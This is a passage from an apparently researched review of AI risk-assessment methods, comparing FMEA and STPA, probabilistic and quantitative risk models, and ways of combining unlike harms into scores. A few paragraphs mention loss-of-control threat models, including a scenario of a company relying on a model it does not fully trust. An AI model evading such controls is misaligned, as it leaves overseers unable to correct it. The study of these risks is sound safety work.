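The analyst links every entry to an earlier one, so a reader can follow the chain from a missing warning on a screen to an unjust decision about a defendant. However, STPA has no equivalent of the Risk Priority Number and does not estimate how likely each scenario is, so a team with a long list needs another way to decide what to fix first.

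### An image generator analysed both ways

The text-to-image study is especially useful because Rismani and colleagues used both methods on the same product. They looked at three stages: how the training data was prepared, how the model was combined with filters in a public demo, and how a filmmaker used that demo to sketch scenes for a client. They followed the standard procedures without adapting them to look for social or ethical problems.

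To learn what people valued, the researchers held three 90-minute workshops with 15 artists from six countries, all of whom had used such models in their work. They also interviewed eight practitioners who had developed or evaluated the models or managed the release of demos. They used what they heard to list the losses for STPA: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. The analysis therefore covered both operational problems, such as a slow tool, and social harms, such as a tool that excludes some artists, from the start.

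For the data stage, the team used a published description of how developers prepared the data for Parti, a Google text-to-image model. The preparation included six filtering steps, which removed material such as adult content and captions that did not match their pictures. Using FMEA, the team found 22 failure modes in these steps. Ten concerned performance, such as image quality, and 12 had clear social or ethical implications. Some of the 12 were already well known. For example, a weak adult-content filter can leave a model able to produce sexual images of people who never consented to them.

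One less familiar failure can start when developers filter captions to keep only English text. The filter may also remove English words that are new or that only certain social groups use. The model then never learns those words and cannot draw what they describe. New words often come from historically marginalised groups, so artists from those groups may find that the tool does not work with their vocabulary and stop using it. Ordinary testing could easily miss the problem if the test captions have been through the same filter, because they will lack the same words.

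The team used STPA to identify 22 unsafe control actions at the data stage and tied each to at least one of three hazards: low-quality training data, harmful content and a lack of diversity. Every action has such a link by definition, since STPA defines an unsafe control action as one that leads to a hazard. The more informative finding is that a single action could lead to both a performance problem and a social one.

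The clearest case is when requirements arrive late. In the team's diagram, responsible AI staff decide what the filters must remove, and a product team builds them. If the requirements arrive too late for the product team to include, all three hazards can follow. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani and colleagues suggest some reasons for the delay. The responsible AI staff may be reviewing too many products at once, or the product team may not have explained until late what the product is for. The product team then falls back on default or outdated filters. The model can still learn from harmful pictures even if each filter works exactly as its makers specified.

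An analyst can follow the method and still miss a social harm. One entry in the 2023 analysis describes a language filter that removes so much text that the dataset becomes too small. The team linked this failure to low quality but not to a lack of diversity, although a language filter is unlikely to remove text from all social groups equally. The team did notice elsewhere that such a filter could delete new English words.

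The analysis of the demo also found problems that testing the model alone would not reveal. The product team adjusted the image model but never saw what the output filter was blocking, so it could not learn from the filter's mistakes. A prompt filter that reflected one group's norms could work badly for another group. At the last stage, whether an output counted as a failure sometimes depended on what the artist wanted, since the work might be meant to provoke.

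Over the three stages, the team listed 47 failure modes with FMEA and 47 unsafe control actions with STPA. Neither list was meant to be complete, so the equal totals do not show that the methods are equally good. The contents of the lists are a better basis for comparison, especially because there is a serious argument that FMEA should not work on AI at all.

### Khlaaf's objection to FMEA

Khlaaf made that argument a few months before the text-to-image study came out. Engineers developed FMEA for hardware, whose parts fail at random. Radiation may disable an electronic component, and engineers can measure how often that happens. Software fails systematically. If two processes can wrongly change the same variable at once, the flaw remains until someone changes the design. Khlaaf argues that measuring random failures will not uncover such flaws, and that a method focused on parts misses harms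 that emerge from the whole system. She thinks machine learning makes both problems worse.

The text-to-image results count against part of this. The FMEA entries name causes such as a wrong threshold, an outdated filter and a missing requirement. These are design or management flaws, and a wrong threshold, for example, will let through the same data every time. The analysts found them with standard FMEA because they could ask how a step might go wrong without assuming that it fails at random.

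Khlaaf's objection applies much more strongly to the scores. An engineer can look up how often a type of valve fails, but there is no comparable failure rate for people choosing a wrong threshold. The occurrence score of 7 in the table is an opinion, as are the two scores it is multiplied by, so the Risk Priority Number of 315 is not a measurement. A team could sensibly use FMEA to find problems at an AI company while putting little weight on these numbers.

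She is also partly right about interactions. The FMEA lists "Nobody required a filter" as a cause, but the team didn't ask who should have set the requirement, or what might have delayed it, until they used STPA. They could have added "agree the requirements" as a step in the FMEA, but they would have had to suspect a problem there already. The STPA diagram showed the handover, so they had to examine it.

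*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes AI-FMEA, a version of FMEA covering failures that start in organisations and governance as well as in data, models and tools. Its examples include unclear rules for escalating a problem and people's tendency to trust automated output. This partly answers Khlaaf, because an analyst using its list of causes would at least consider management problems. It helps less with harmful combinations of causes that nobody has listed.

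Another reason for caution about the 12 social failure modes is that the analysts may have found them because they knew what to look for. The analysts were researchers in responsible AI and had discussed a taxonomy of social harms with the artists at the workshops. Engineers who had never thought about language and social groups could follow the same FMEA steps and record only that the language filter removed too much text.

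Khlaaf would keep FMEA for defects in components, as part of a broader assessment, and recommends methods such as STPA for complex interactions. She therefore disagrees with Rismani and colleagues mostly about how much FMEA can do on its own.

### Defining the operating conditions first

Khlaaf's alternative begins with the operational design domain, the description of a system's working conditions that she borrowed from self-driving cars. For other AI systems, she proposes five categories:

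- the field of use, such as health or finance
- the people involved, including users, data labellers and the people whose data the system uses
- the part of the system through which a harm could arise, such as the training data or the interface
- protected characteristics, such as race, disability or age
- assets, such as data, money and staff

Assessors look for hazards by working through these categories and their combinations. The template has a field for each category, and assessors must consider each one even if it seems irrelevant. The entry under protected characteristics is "not applicable" for the self-driving car whose software produces "not a number" instead of a speed limit, but it is race for the skin-cancer tool. An engineer who would otherwise have recorded only a gap in the training data therefore has to consider whose cancers the tool will miss. After adding safeguards, the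 assessors rate each hazard again and repeat the process until no unacceptable risk is left.

This approach also makes general-purpose models easier to assess. Khlaaf thinks assessors should examine such a model separately for each intended use, much as aviation regulators approve particular aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general. An assessor could then reach definite conclusions about a chatbot that helps nurses write notes without considering everything else the model might do.

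Khlaaf's template has no place to record who gives instructions to whom, so the late filtering requirements would be easy to overlook. Her criticism of measuring failure rates also applies to her own risk ratings, which depend on likelihoods she does not specify. She illustrates the template with three sample hazards but does not use it to assess a complete system, so for now it shows more about what an assessor should ask than about what an assessment would find.

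### Adapting STPA to AI

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three AI systems and used the experience to write a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). The first system, under development at a Dutch hospital, predicts late-onset sepsis, a dangerous illness in premature babies, before doctors suspect it. The second, from a Canadian research project, is an artificial pancreas whose algorithm sets a diabetic patient's insulin doses without a human approving each one. The third is the use of text-to-image tools for storyboarding, which the team had already analysed in 2023.

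The basic steps of STPA worked for all three, but the team had to adapt them. Safety engineers usually start with losses such as death, injury and damage to property. PHASE adds performance losses, such as wasted time, and "sociotechnical" losses, such as loss of privacy or diversity. For the sepsis tool, analysts list a baby's death, a doctor's wasted time and a leak of patient data together. PHASE also tells analysts to study how people develop and use a model, not just the model itself, because developers control the data and the design but can't control exactly what the model learns.

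Hospital policy can also change who is in control. Doctors who are free to ignore the sepsis alarm are at the top of the control structure, and the alarm is feedback to them. If the hospital requires them to act on the alarm, the software effectively controls what they do, even if everyone still calls it decision support. A false alarm is then more likely to lead to unnecessary antibiotics. A change in hospital policy can therefore require a different analysis even when the model's code stays the same.

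The last main adaptation deals with systems that change. Developers may retrain a model, or customers may find new uses for it, faster than anyone updates the safeguards. Engineers using traditional STPA do not usually consider this, because they mostly apply it to machines with fixed capabilities. PHASE treats this lag as a separate type of loss scenario and has analysts revise their diagrams as the system changes.

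In the sepsis case, the analysts traced technical faults to possible harm to patients. One hazard is that the training data contain measurements taken only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model that relied on them could look accurate in tests but be unable to warn doctors before they suspected sepsis themselves. A doctor who heard no alarm might then assume the baby was at low risk and delay a blood test. The analysts also found that developers who adjust the model for the best overall accuracy may leave it working less well for some groups of patients, which could lead to unfair treatment.

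In the insulin case, the team first analysed the artificial pancreas in operation and found 17 unsafe control actions. All concerned too much or too little insulin, and none related directly to a social or ethical risk. The team then looked at how developers design the algorithm and found that the simulated patients they train it on might not represent some populations, who could then get the wrong doses. On the diagram of the working device, a wrong dose for someone from a neglected group looks like any other wrong dose. A careful safety analysis that covered only the device in operation would have shown no sign of discrimination, even though one motive for the project was that clinical trials often leave out minority groups.

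PHASE is also limited because it describes relationships as control and feedback, which suits a doctor ordering a test better than colleagues reaching a decision together. Analysts can also leave social factors out of a diagram, so the team suggests that several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare results. The guideline does not cover how to write detailed safety requirements, so a company would need other guidance to turn a list of scenarios into product changes.

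Other researchers have extended STPA similarly. For example, *E-LENS* (2025) uses it to check AI systems against ethical requirements and counts loss of fairness as a loss, alongside damage to assets or reputation.

### STPA for the most advanced models

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Mylius found that developers' safety frameworks described workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way to identify hazards. He argues that without one, a company cannot be very confident that it has found all the significant risks.

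Mylius tested STPA on a published scenario in which an AI company uses a model it does not fully trust to help with its own research. He identified causes that an unstructured discussion might miss, including delays in human decisions and misleading feedback. He did not run such a discussion for comparison, so his paper does not show how many of these causes experts would have found anyway. He recommends using STPA to supplement model testing and emergency plans, or to check them for gaps.

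In a follow-up, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) combined STPA with two related methods. They set FMEA aside because, like Khlaaf, they thought it focused too much on individual components. They used public documents to describe a typical frontier AI company and found that the published frameworks included some important safety tasks without specifying who performs them. The companies may well have assigned these tasks internally, but an outsider cannot tell.

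Both papers are closer to operational safety than to an integrated assessment. Mylius lists only losses to the company, such as lost productivity, a damaged reputation and fines, though he notes that a full analysis could include losses to other people. Carlucci and colleagues recognise that a company's loss may cause a much larger one for society, but they take the company's point of view to keep the analysis manageable. STPA allows for wider losses, as the artists' list showed. But its later steps all follow from the initial list of losses, so the analysis will not trace a public harm that is missing from that list.

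### Cost, consistency and untested predictions

In the text-to-image study, the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each method at each stage, not counting the workshops and interviews. A full analysis of a product would take much longer. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes the effort STPA requires, rather than doubts about its value, as the main obstacle to wider use, and presents a tool that uses language models to do some of the work. Its developers also ran STPA on the tool itself and found new hazards, such as a report being emailed with unresolved errors.

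The best direct comparison of the methods comes from outside AI. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), participants analysed safety-critical software with different methods. Those using STPA scored 12% higher on effectiveness than those using FMEA but took 22 minutes longer on average. Participants found the two methods about equally easy to understand and use. This supports the view that STPA is worth some extra time for software, but we cannot conclude from it whether STPA is also better at finding discrimination or lost access to services.

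The AI studies cannot settle that, because in each one the authors did the analysis themselves. They chose the systems, drew the diagrams and judged whether the results were useful. Another team might have drawn different diagrams and found different hazards, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge about their own work. There are also few cases. Storyboarding appears in both studies led by Rismani, so between them they cover three systems, and the two medical ones were still research projects.

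None of the researchers compared their predictions with harm that happened later. Rismani and colleagues checked their text-to-image findings against the existing literature, which can confirm known problems but offers little evidence about new ones. The closest to a real-world check is a Google pilot cited by Mylius, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on an STPA of a service's reliability. They concluded that finding the same defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but the engineers made that judgement in hindsight, and it concerns breakdowns rather than social harms.

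Researchers could test the methods by recording their predictions before a system's release and comparing them with later incidents. A possible starting point is *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), which uses ideas from both FMEA and STPA to sort real incidents by who suffered harm and what went wrong. But incident records would suit some predictions better than others. A leak of sensitive data may well make the news, but an artist who stops using an image generator because it does not work with words her community uses will probably never file a report.

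## Numerical models of the path from system to society

An STPA can leave a team with dozens of ways for a system to hurt people and no estimate of how likely any of them is. Researchers who build numerical risk models try to supply that estimate. The usual starting point is a definition of risk that Kaplan and Garrick published in 1981. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, write it as a set of triplets:

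R = {⟨s₁, f₁, c₁⟩, ⟨s₂, f₂, c₂⟩, …, ⟨sₙ, fₙ, cₙ⟩}

Each triplet contains a scenario (s), its likelihood (f) and its consequences (c), which can be of several kinds. With made-up figures, a benefits office might list:

| Scenario | Likelihood | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| The online portal goes down for two days | Once every two years | 4,000 families receive their payments late |
| The system works as specified, but claimants cannot get errors corrected because the office has closed its counters | Almost certain each year | About 150 elderly people lose payments, and trust in the office falls |

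The outage is an operational failure, while the closed counters lead to a societal harm even though nothing breaks. Both belong on the list because the definition covers anything that could hurt someone, whatever the cause. Late payments and lost trust need a common unit only if someone wants a single total.

The entry about the counters also shows where the definition is awkward. An outage either happens or doesn't, so its likelihood is useful. A harm that goes on all year is almost certain, so the assessor mainly needs to know how many people it affects and how badly. The methods come from industries that worry about rare accidents, so assessors who borrow them can easily spend most of their effort on estimating likelihood.

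### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to work out which sequences of events could damage a reactor's core and how probable each one is. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, adapted the method to general-purpose AI. An engineer can combine the known failure rates of generators and circuit breakers, but a neural network doesn't divide into parts like these. Assessors therefore start from a taxonomy of the system's "aspects", in four categories:

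- capabilities, meaning what the system can do, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as what it knows about biology or software flaws
- affordances, meaning the inputs, connections and surroundings that let it act, such as internet access
- impact domains, meaning the parts of life where harm occurs, such as people's privacy or public institutions

Assessors examine the aspects one at a time. For example, they assume that the system is as good at planning as it plausibly could be, keep everything else the same, and consider what harm would become possible. They can also examine combinations, since cybersecurity knowledge is more dangerous in a system with privileged access to a network.

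Wisakanto and colleagues also consider harm from incompetence, where a system fails at something people want, and from competence, where it causes harm by "succeeding at something we don't want". Incompetence is close to an operational failure. They expect competence to cause the larger harms. It is also harder to test for, because standard measures such as accuracy mostly detect failures. An assessor who follows the framework therefore has to look for both operational and societal harms.

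### From a biased diagnosis to a public health problem

The next task is to trace a pathway from an aspect of the system, through a hazard and any intermediate steps, to a harm in one of the impact domains. Along the way, assessors identify "propagation operators", which are ways for a harm to spread or grow. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of an AI system that makes biased diagnoses. They name the operators but don't give probabilities, so the ones in this table are invented:

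| What happens | Propagation operator | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| The system makes more errors for one group of patients | Skew | 0.5 |
| Many hospitals adopt similar systems, so the same group does badly in all of them | Correlation | 0.2 |
| Medical practice adapts to the systems, and doctors stop catching the errors | Entrainment | 0.3 |

Multiplying these gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03, or a 3% chance within the period the assessment covers. Small harms also add up as more patients go through the system, making the outcome more severe. Suppose the assessors expect about 1,000 deaths.

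The framework uses broad bands instead of exact figures, to avoid false precision. Most likelihood bands span a factor of ten, and 3% falls in the band from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. The six severity levels begin at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. After the first, these thresholds are rounded products of successive Fibonacci numbers (21, 21 × 34, 21 × 34 × 55, and so on), to reflect how harms can cascade. A thousand deaths is therefore level three, "severe". A lookup table then gives the scenario a risk level of 6 on a scale from 0 to 9.

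Because the bands are broad, a bad guess changes the risk level only slightly. If the last probability should have been 0.03, the level drops only from 6 to 5. Operational failures go on the same scale. A hospital outage with more than a 1 in 10 chance of costing $20 million would be a 4.

Assessors also record their evidence and assumptions, and how much the estimate would change if an assumption were wrong. In a team, each member first makes an estimate alone. Members whose estimates differ widely then compare their reasoning, and the team keeps the highest estimate that remains. This guards against underestimating a risk, but it also biases the results upward, which is a problem for anyone weighing them against a system's benefits.

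The framework comes with a spreadsheet workbook, whose main output is a report card showing the highest risk level for each group of aspects and for the whole system. The report card can look the same whether a system has one scenario at level 6 or twenty, so readers also need the matrix, which counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood. Assessors can also sort scenarios into six societal dimensions, including "governance breakdown" and "social fabric erosion". A log records the reasoning.

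The workbook covers some societal harms less well than this suggests. Its severity table has rows for deaths, money, jobs, conflict, the economy, the environment and social disruption, but none for discrimination or lost rights. Assessors studying families who were wrongly refused benefits would probably have to convert the harm into dollars, since the lowest level of social disruption begins at large-scale protests. Propagation operators are also optional, and Wisakanto and colleagues leave them out of the setting they recommend for standard assessments. An assessor using that setting could find the biased diagnoses without tracing how they spread to other hospitals.

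The tool is also new. The project's website, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, dates the alpha version to November 2024. Another of its pages, *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, warns that the ready-made examples may narrow assessors' thinking and that rapid progress in AI may soon make an assessment outdated.

### SaferAI's scenario models

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, want to estimate harm in units such as dollars per year. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes one way governments could use such estimates. Developers would model the risks of their own systems, using scenarios from methods such as STPA, and independent experts would audit the risk models. Before certifying a system for deployment, regulators would compare the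 results with a limit on the risk society will tolerate. Under Article 9 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, providers judge for themselves whether the residual risk is acceptable.

US aviation rules already set a limit like this. Failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Touzet and colleagues leave it to policymakers to set the equivalent limit for AI, because it depends on how much risk people are willing to accept.

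Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate the expected damage from people misusing AI to attack others by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. For example, if 50 criminal groups each make 4 attempts a year, 6% of attempts succeed and each success causes $500,000 in damage, the expected damage is 50 × 4 × 0.06 × $500,000, or $6 million a year. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, the expected damage rises to $24 million a year.

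The modellers calculate the success rate from the probabilities of smaller steps. If an attacker has to get into a network and then run malicious code, the modellers multiply the probabilities of the two steps. If the attacker has two independent ways in, with success probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 0.44.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine cyberattack scenarios, including ransomware and disruption of infrastructure. They first used past attacks and threat intelligence to estimate the risk with little or no AI. To estimate how much risk AI adds, they linked it to results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

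### How the experts made their estimates

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effect for one of the nine scenarios. In a typical question, they had to imagine a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty and estimate the chance that a criminal group using it could develop a particular piece of malware. The method calls for about five difficulty levels for each factor. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements and estimated again.

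The modellers turned each expert's answers into a curve. For a quantity such as the number of attacks, the average of the curve is (a + 4m + b) / 6, where a and b are its lowest and highest values and m is the most likely. A computer then picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's curves and calculated the damage. It repeated this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, to produce a range of possible damages. The range is wider when experts disagree.

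A single model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also had a language model play cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. A human expert checked its estimates for implausible ones. Its probabilities were close to the human experts', but it predicted less total risk and was more certain, especially about very capable AI. Using a language model this way saves expert time when filling in a large model, but its estimates are a poor guide to how uncertain the result is.

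For seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of the time than without AI. It was significantly higher still for a hypothetical system that could reliably do every task in the benchmarks. All four factors contributed, so AI helped attackers make more attempts as well as better ones. Human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

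Some evidence suggests that expert review catches mistakes. In one test, the researchers sent a reviewer twelve probabilities from a scenario without AI, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. This is reassuring about careless errors, but the test involved only one reviewer and doesn't show that the other nine figures were right.

Even an accurate dollar figure would be an incomplete estimate of societal harm. A ransomware attack on a hospital may delay treatment and reduce trust in the health service, and neither appears in the total unless someone puts a price on it. Murray and colleagues also expect their method to underestimate risks where a few enormous losses dominate, and recommend modelling those separately.

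### Adding people, organisations and society

Flehmig and colleagues argue that the standard formula makes it easy to overlook how well people, organisations and technology work together. They multiply the whole set of triplets by a new variable, socio-technical alignment:

R = STA × {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}

The variable is greater than 0 and at most 2. A value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged, a lower value reduces it and a higher one increases it. The variable depends on the AI's transparency, the operators' competence and trust in the AI, and the strength of the organisation's training and safety culture.

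Their example is a system for refuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI predicts whether leaking gas will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, so that operators can act before an automatic shutdown. Adding a monitor for the AI and a check on its input data should reduce missed leaks, and the usual formula would give a lower risk. But the operators now have more to understand, and the monitor may contradict the AI or their own judgement. Unless the company also updates its training and procedures, the operators may respond worse to a real warning.

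That is a good reason to examine the operators' work again after adding a safeguard. It is less clear that a multiplier helps. Flehmig and colleagues don't give a formula for calculating it or a value for either design, and they acknowledge that their example doesn't validate it. If an assessor has already estimated how often operators ignore a warning, multiplying by a figure for poor training counts the same problem twice. Because the multiplier can't exceed 2, even the worst fit can only double the risk, whereas the likelihood bands in the framework by Wisakanto and colleagues are tenfold. An assessor could instead revise the probability that operators respond correctly, so that readers can see which part of the estimate changed and why.

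Gandhi and colleagues look beyond the organisation to the country where people use the AI, and propose measuring its vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. Vulnerability covers background conditions, such as how heavily the country relies on digital services. Coping capacity is its ability to respond and recover straight after a shock, for instance with emergency services or stocks of medicine. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training more cybersecurity specialists.

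A country's defences affect different parts of a risk estimate. In a SaferAI model, quick patching would lower the chance that an attacker gets in, and good emergency services would reduce the damage from a successful attack. The modellers base their starting estimates on past attacks, which already reflect the victims' defences, so assessors should adjust only for how the country they are assessing differs from those victims.

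Gandhi and colleagues tried the approach on Australia, using public data on cyber, chemical and biological risks. They found weaknesses, including gaps in the cybersecurity workforce and in stockpiles for health emergencies. They did not attempt an overall score, and they found it hard to say whether Australia was resilient enough because they had no agreed ideal or comparable results for other countries. So far, an assessor can use the framework to decide which way to adjust an estimate, but not by how much.

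### Objections from the 2026 workshop

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Murray and Wisakanto co-wrote it, so some of the objections come from people who want these methods to succeed.

The most basic problem is that nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose system might fail. In 1975, the US Reactor Safety Study showed that engineers could break a nuclear accident into smaller events, give each a probability and combine them. This works if they can specify in advance how the plant might fail. But people use language models in open-ended settings, the models' reasoning is opaque, and their mistakes can be hard to spot. The assessors' total will leave out the risk from any scenario they didn't think of, however carefully they estimate the rest.

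Wisakanto and colleagues accept that their framework cannot find every risk. They would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than a precise answer about a narrow risk. Murray and colleagues mostly choose kinds of attack that have happened before, and argue that novel ones probably make up a small share of the risk over the next twelve months. That argument is reasonable for an estimate of ordinary cybercrime over one year, but weak for an estimate of a rare catastrophe. Both approaches leave out the risk from any scenario that nobody thought of.

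There are also few recorded harms that can be linked directly to AI. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore rely on experts, as the nuclear industry does. They argue that exact numbers at least let critics see where they disagree, and that such numbers can be proved wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and damage hardly changes, the modellers know they have to review the model. A prediction of "significantly" more damage is much harder to disprove. But recorded losses from cybercrime also depend on defences and on how many victims report them, so one year's figures may not show whether a prediction was right. Until someone compares predictions with recorded losses, agreement among experts does not show that their estimates are accurate.

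People and AI systems also change over time, as attackers adopt new tactics, defenders fix weaknesses and developers release new models. Jackson and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot handle so many interacting variables or adjust their probabilities as conditions change. SaferAI ties its estimates to benchmark scores, so that modellers can test a new AI system and read off the estimated risk without consulting the experts again. This accounts for some changes in AI, but only until systems can do all the benchmark's tasks, after which it can't show which systems are stronger. It doesn't account for changes in people, because experts' estimates of the chance of a break-in depend on assumptions about the defences, which can change.

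The workshop paper compares SaferAI's approach with a proposal to set risk thresholds using Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one event depends on others. Modellers can update such a network with new evidence from tests or incidents. SaferAI also uses a simplified Bayesian network to combine its estimates. But larger networks are harder to compute and require many more probabilities from experts, who already struggle to give reliable ones.

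### Which societal harms have estimates

Of the harms covered here, financial damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks has the most developed estimates, but even these are better for comparing scenarios than for setting a budget. For biological attacks, Murray and colleagues cite estimates that depend on hypothetical test results. An example is how much more likely an epidemic would become if AI helped more science students make a dangerous virus. Loss of control over an AI system is even harder to estimate because there is no pre-AI level of risk to compare it with.

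None of these models provides a credible figure for job losses across an economy, weakened public trust or the convergence of people's writing. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as labour market disruption. Jackson and colleagues leave labour displacement and algorithmic bias out of their paper. Wisakanto and colleagues have categories for harms like these, but assessors still have to produce the estimates.

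Some of the harm from discrimination occurs close enough to the system to be counted. Suppose a hospital screens 20,000 patients with darker skin each year, 1% of them have skin cancer, and its classifier misses 20% of those cancers instead of the 10% it misses in other patients. The higher error rate means 20 more missed cancers a year. The hospital can calculate this from its own records and test results, without a panel of experts. It has no comparable data on how many patients will stop trusting their doctors as a result, or how medical practice will change if other hospitals buy the same tool. An assessor should give the number of missed cancers and describe the other effects in words.

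## Whether unlike harms can be combined in one score

A hospital board that receives a count of missed cancers and a paragraph about lost trust still has to make one decision about the classifier. Aggregation, which means combining ratings of different harms into one score or one verdict, would make that decision look easier. There are four main positions on how far to take it:

- give the system one numerical score
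- rate physical, financial and social harms on a common severity scale
- rate each harm separately, without averaging
- rate each harm separately and set limits that no benefit can offset

The case for each rests on argument and arithmetic. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found little rigorous research on whether risk matrices, one of the most popular ways of rating risks, improved decisions.

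### An invented benefits office

In this invented example, a benefits office has 9,000 eligible applicants, 7,000 in group A and 2,000 in group B. It is choosing between two designs of a system that flags applications as ineligible. If the system flags an eligible person, that person gets no money until an appeal succeeds.

| | Wrong flags in group A | Wrong flags in group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
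| Design 1 | 4%, or 280 people | 8%, or 160 people | 440 people |
| Design 2 | 5.5%, or 385 people | 5.5%, or 110 people | 495 people |

Outages also delay 80 applications under either design.

Design 1 wrongly flags 4.9% of all eligible applicants and design 2 wrongly flags 5.5%. If the specification requires an overall rate below 5%, only design 2, the one that treats the groups equally, fails.

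### One numerical score

To get a single score, the office has to choose weights. If it counts a wrong flag as 1 and a delay as 0.2, design 1 scores 440 + (80 × 0.2) = 456 and design 2 scores 495 + (80 × 0.2) = 511. A lower score means less harm, so the office would choose design 1.

The best argument for this approach is that anyone can see and test the weights. Suppose a critic thinks a wrong flag does more damage in group B, whose members have less money to fall back on. If each wrong flag in group B counts as much as w wrong flags in group A, the totals are 280 + 160w under design 1 and 385 + 110w under design 2, which are equal when w = 2.1. By this count, the office should prefer design 2 only if it thinks a wrong flag in group B is more than 2.1 times as bad as one in group A. People can argue about that figure more usefully than about whether design 2 is "fairer".

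*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) recommends that assessors use real quantities throughout. They would estimate ranges and run simulations, much as SaferAI's researchers do, and then compare the losses with what the organisation is willing to accept. Statistical tests can also show when two factors mostly measure the same thing.

Combining harms in one score works well when they share a natural unit, such as money. It doesn't determine how many delayed payments are as bad as one wrongful refusal. The 0.2 in the example is a value judgement that no simulation can check. The total of 456 also doesn't show that design 1 is twice as likely to flag an eligible person in group B as one in group A.

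### Why multiplying ranks misleads

Many organisations want a score without estimating real quantities, so they multiply ranks, as FMEA analysts do to get a Risk Priority Number. A fault that would stop every payment for a month, with severity 10, occurrence 1 and detection 5, scores 10 × 1 × 5 = 50. A confusing sentence in a routine letter, with severity 2, occurrence 5 and detection 5, also scores 50. A team working through its list by score would treat the two as equally urgent.

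Multiplying ranks is a problem because they only give an order. Severity 10 is worse than severity 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. If the team numbered the top level 20 instead of 10, the order of the levels would stay the same, but the payment fault would score 100. Krisper points out that nobody would try to multiply the words "high risk" and "moderate impact", but people readily do so once the words have numbers attached.

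Multiplying ranks can mislead even when the ranks stand for real quantities. Suppose each step up a scale means ten times more. A risk with ranks 4 and 1 has the same product as a risk with ranks 2 and 2, but it is ten times as large, because 10⁴ × 10¹ = 10⁵, while 10² × 10² = 10⁴. Adding the ranks would put these two risks in the right order. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), a paper on IT security, describes realistic scales on which two risks can have the same multiplied score and differ by a factor of almost one thousand.

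The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), on radiotherapy, uses FMEA scores but discusses their weaknesses in an appendix. According to the appendix, it isn't formally valid to claim "twice the risk" or to average several raters' scores. Multiplication can also give too much weight to middling ratings, so a higher score doesn't reliably mean a higher risk.

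Krisper has two further objections to FMEA. Its severity scale runs from annoyances through lost functions to safety failures, as if these were all amounts of one thing. A good detection rating also greatly lowers the score without making the hazard less severe. The second objection is only partly right, since catching a wrong flag before the rent is due does reduce the harm. But that depends on someone acting in time, and assessors can account for it when they estimate how likely the harm is.

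### One severity scale for every kind of harm

Khlaaf keeps severity and frequency visible instead of turning them into one number. Her hazard risk index, adapted from a US military standard, gives each hazard a code made up of a number for severity and a letter for frequency. The letters run from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Her severity scale, slightly shortened here, puts very different harms in the same category:

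| Category | Examples of harm |
|---|---|
| 1, catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, significant loss of systems or assets |
| 2, critical | Discrimination or manipulation that may cause mental or physical harm; serious errors affecting many people; considerable loss of assets |
| 3, major | Injury or serious errors affecting a few people; moderate loss of assets |
| 4, minor | Injury or errors that cause no long-term harm; negligible loss of assets |

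One of her examples is a language model whose biased output disproportionately harms or benefits some groups. She rates the severity as critical, because discrimination may injure several people physically or mentally. She rates the frequency as occasional, which covers probabilities between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. These two ratings give the hazard the code 2C.

A common scale lets engineers and rights specialists put their findings in one list. Khlaaf's scale puts discrimination in the same category as a considerable financial loss, so a team using it can't treat discrimination as a separate matter for the lawyers. The team also doesn't have to put a price on discrimination.

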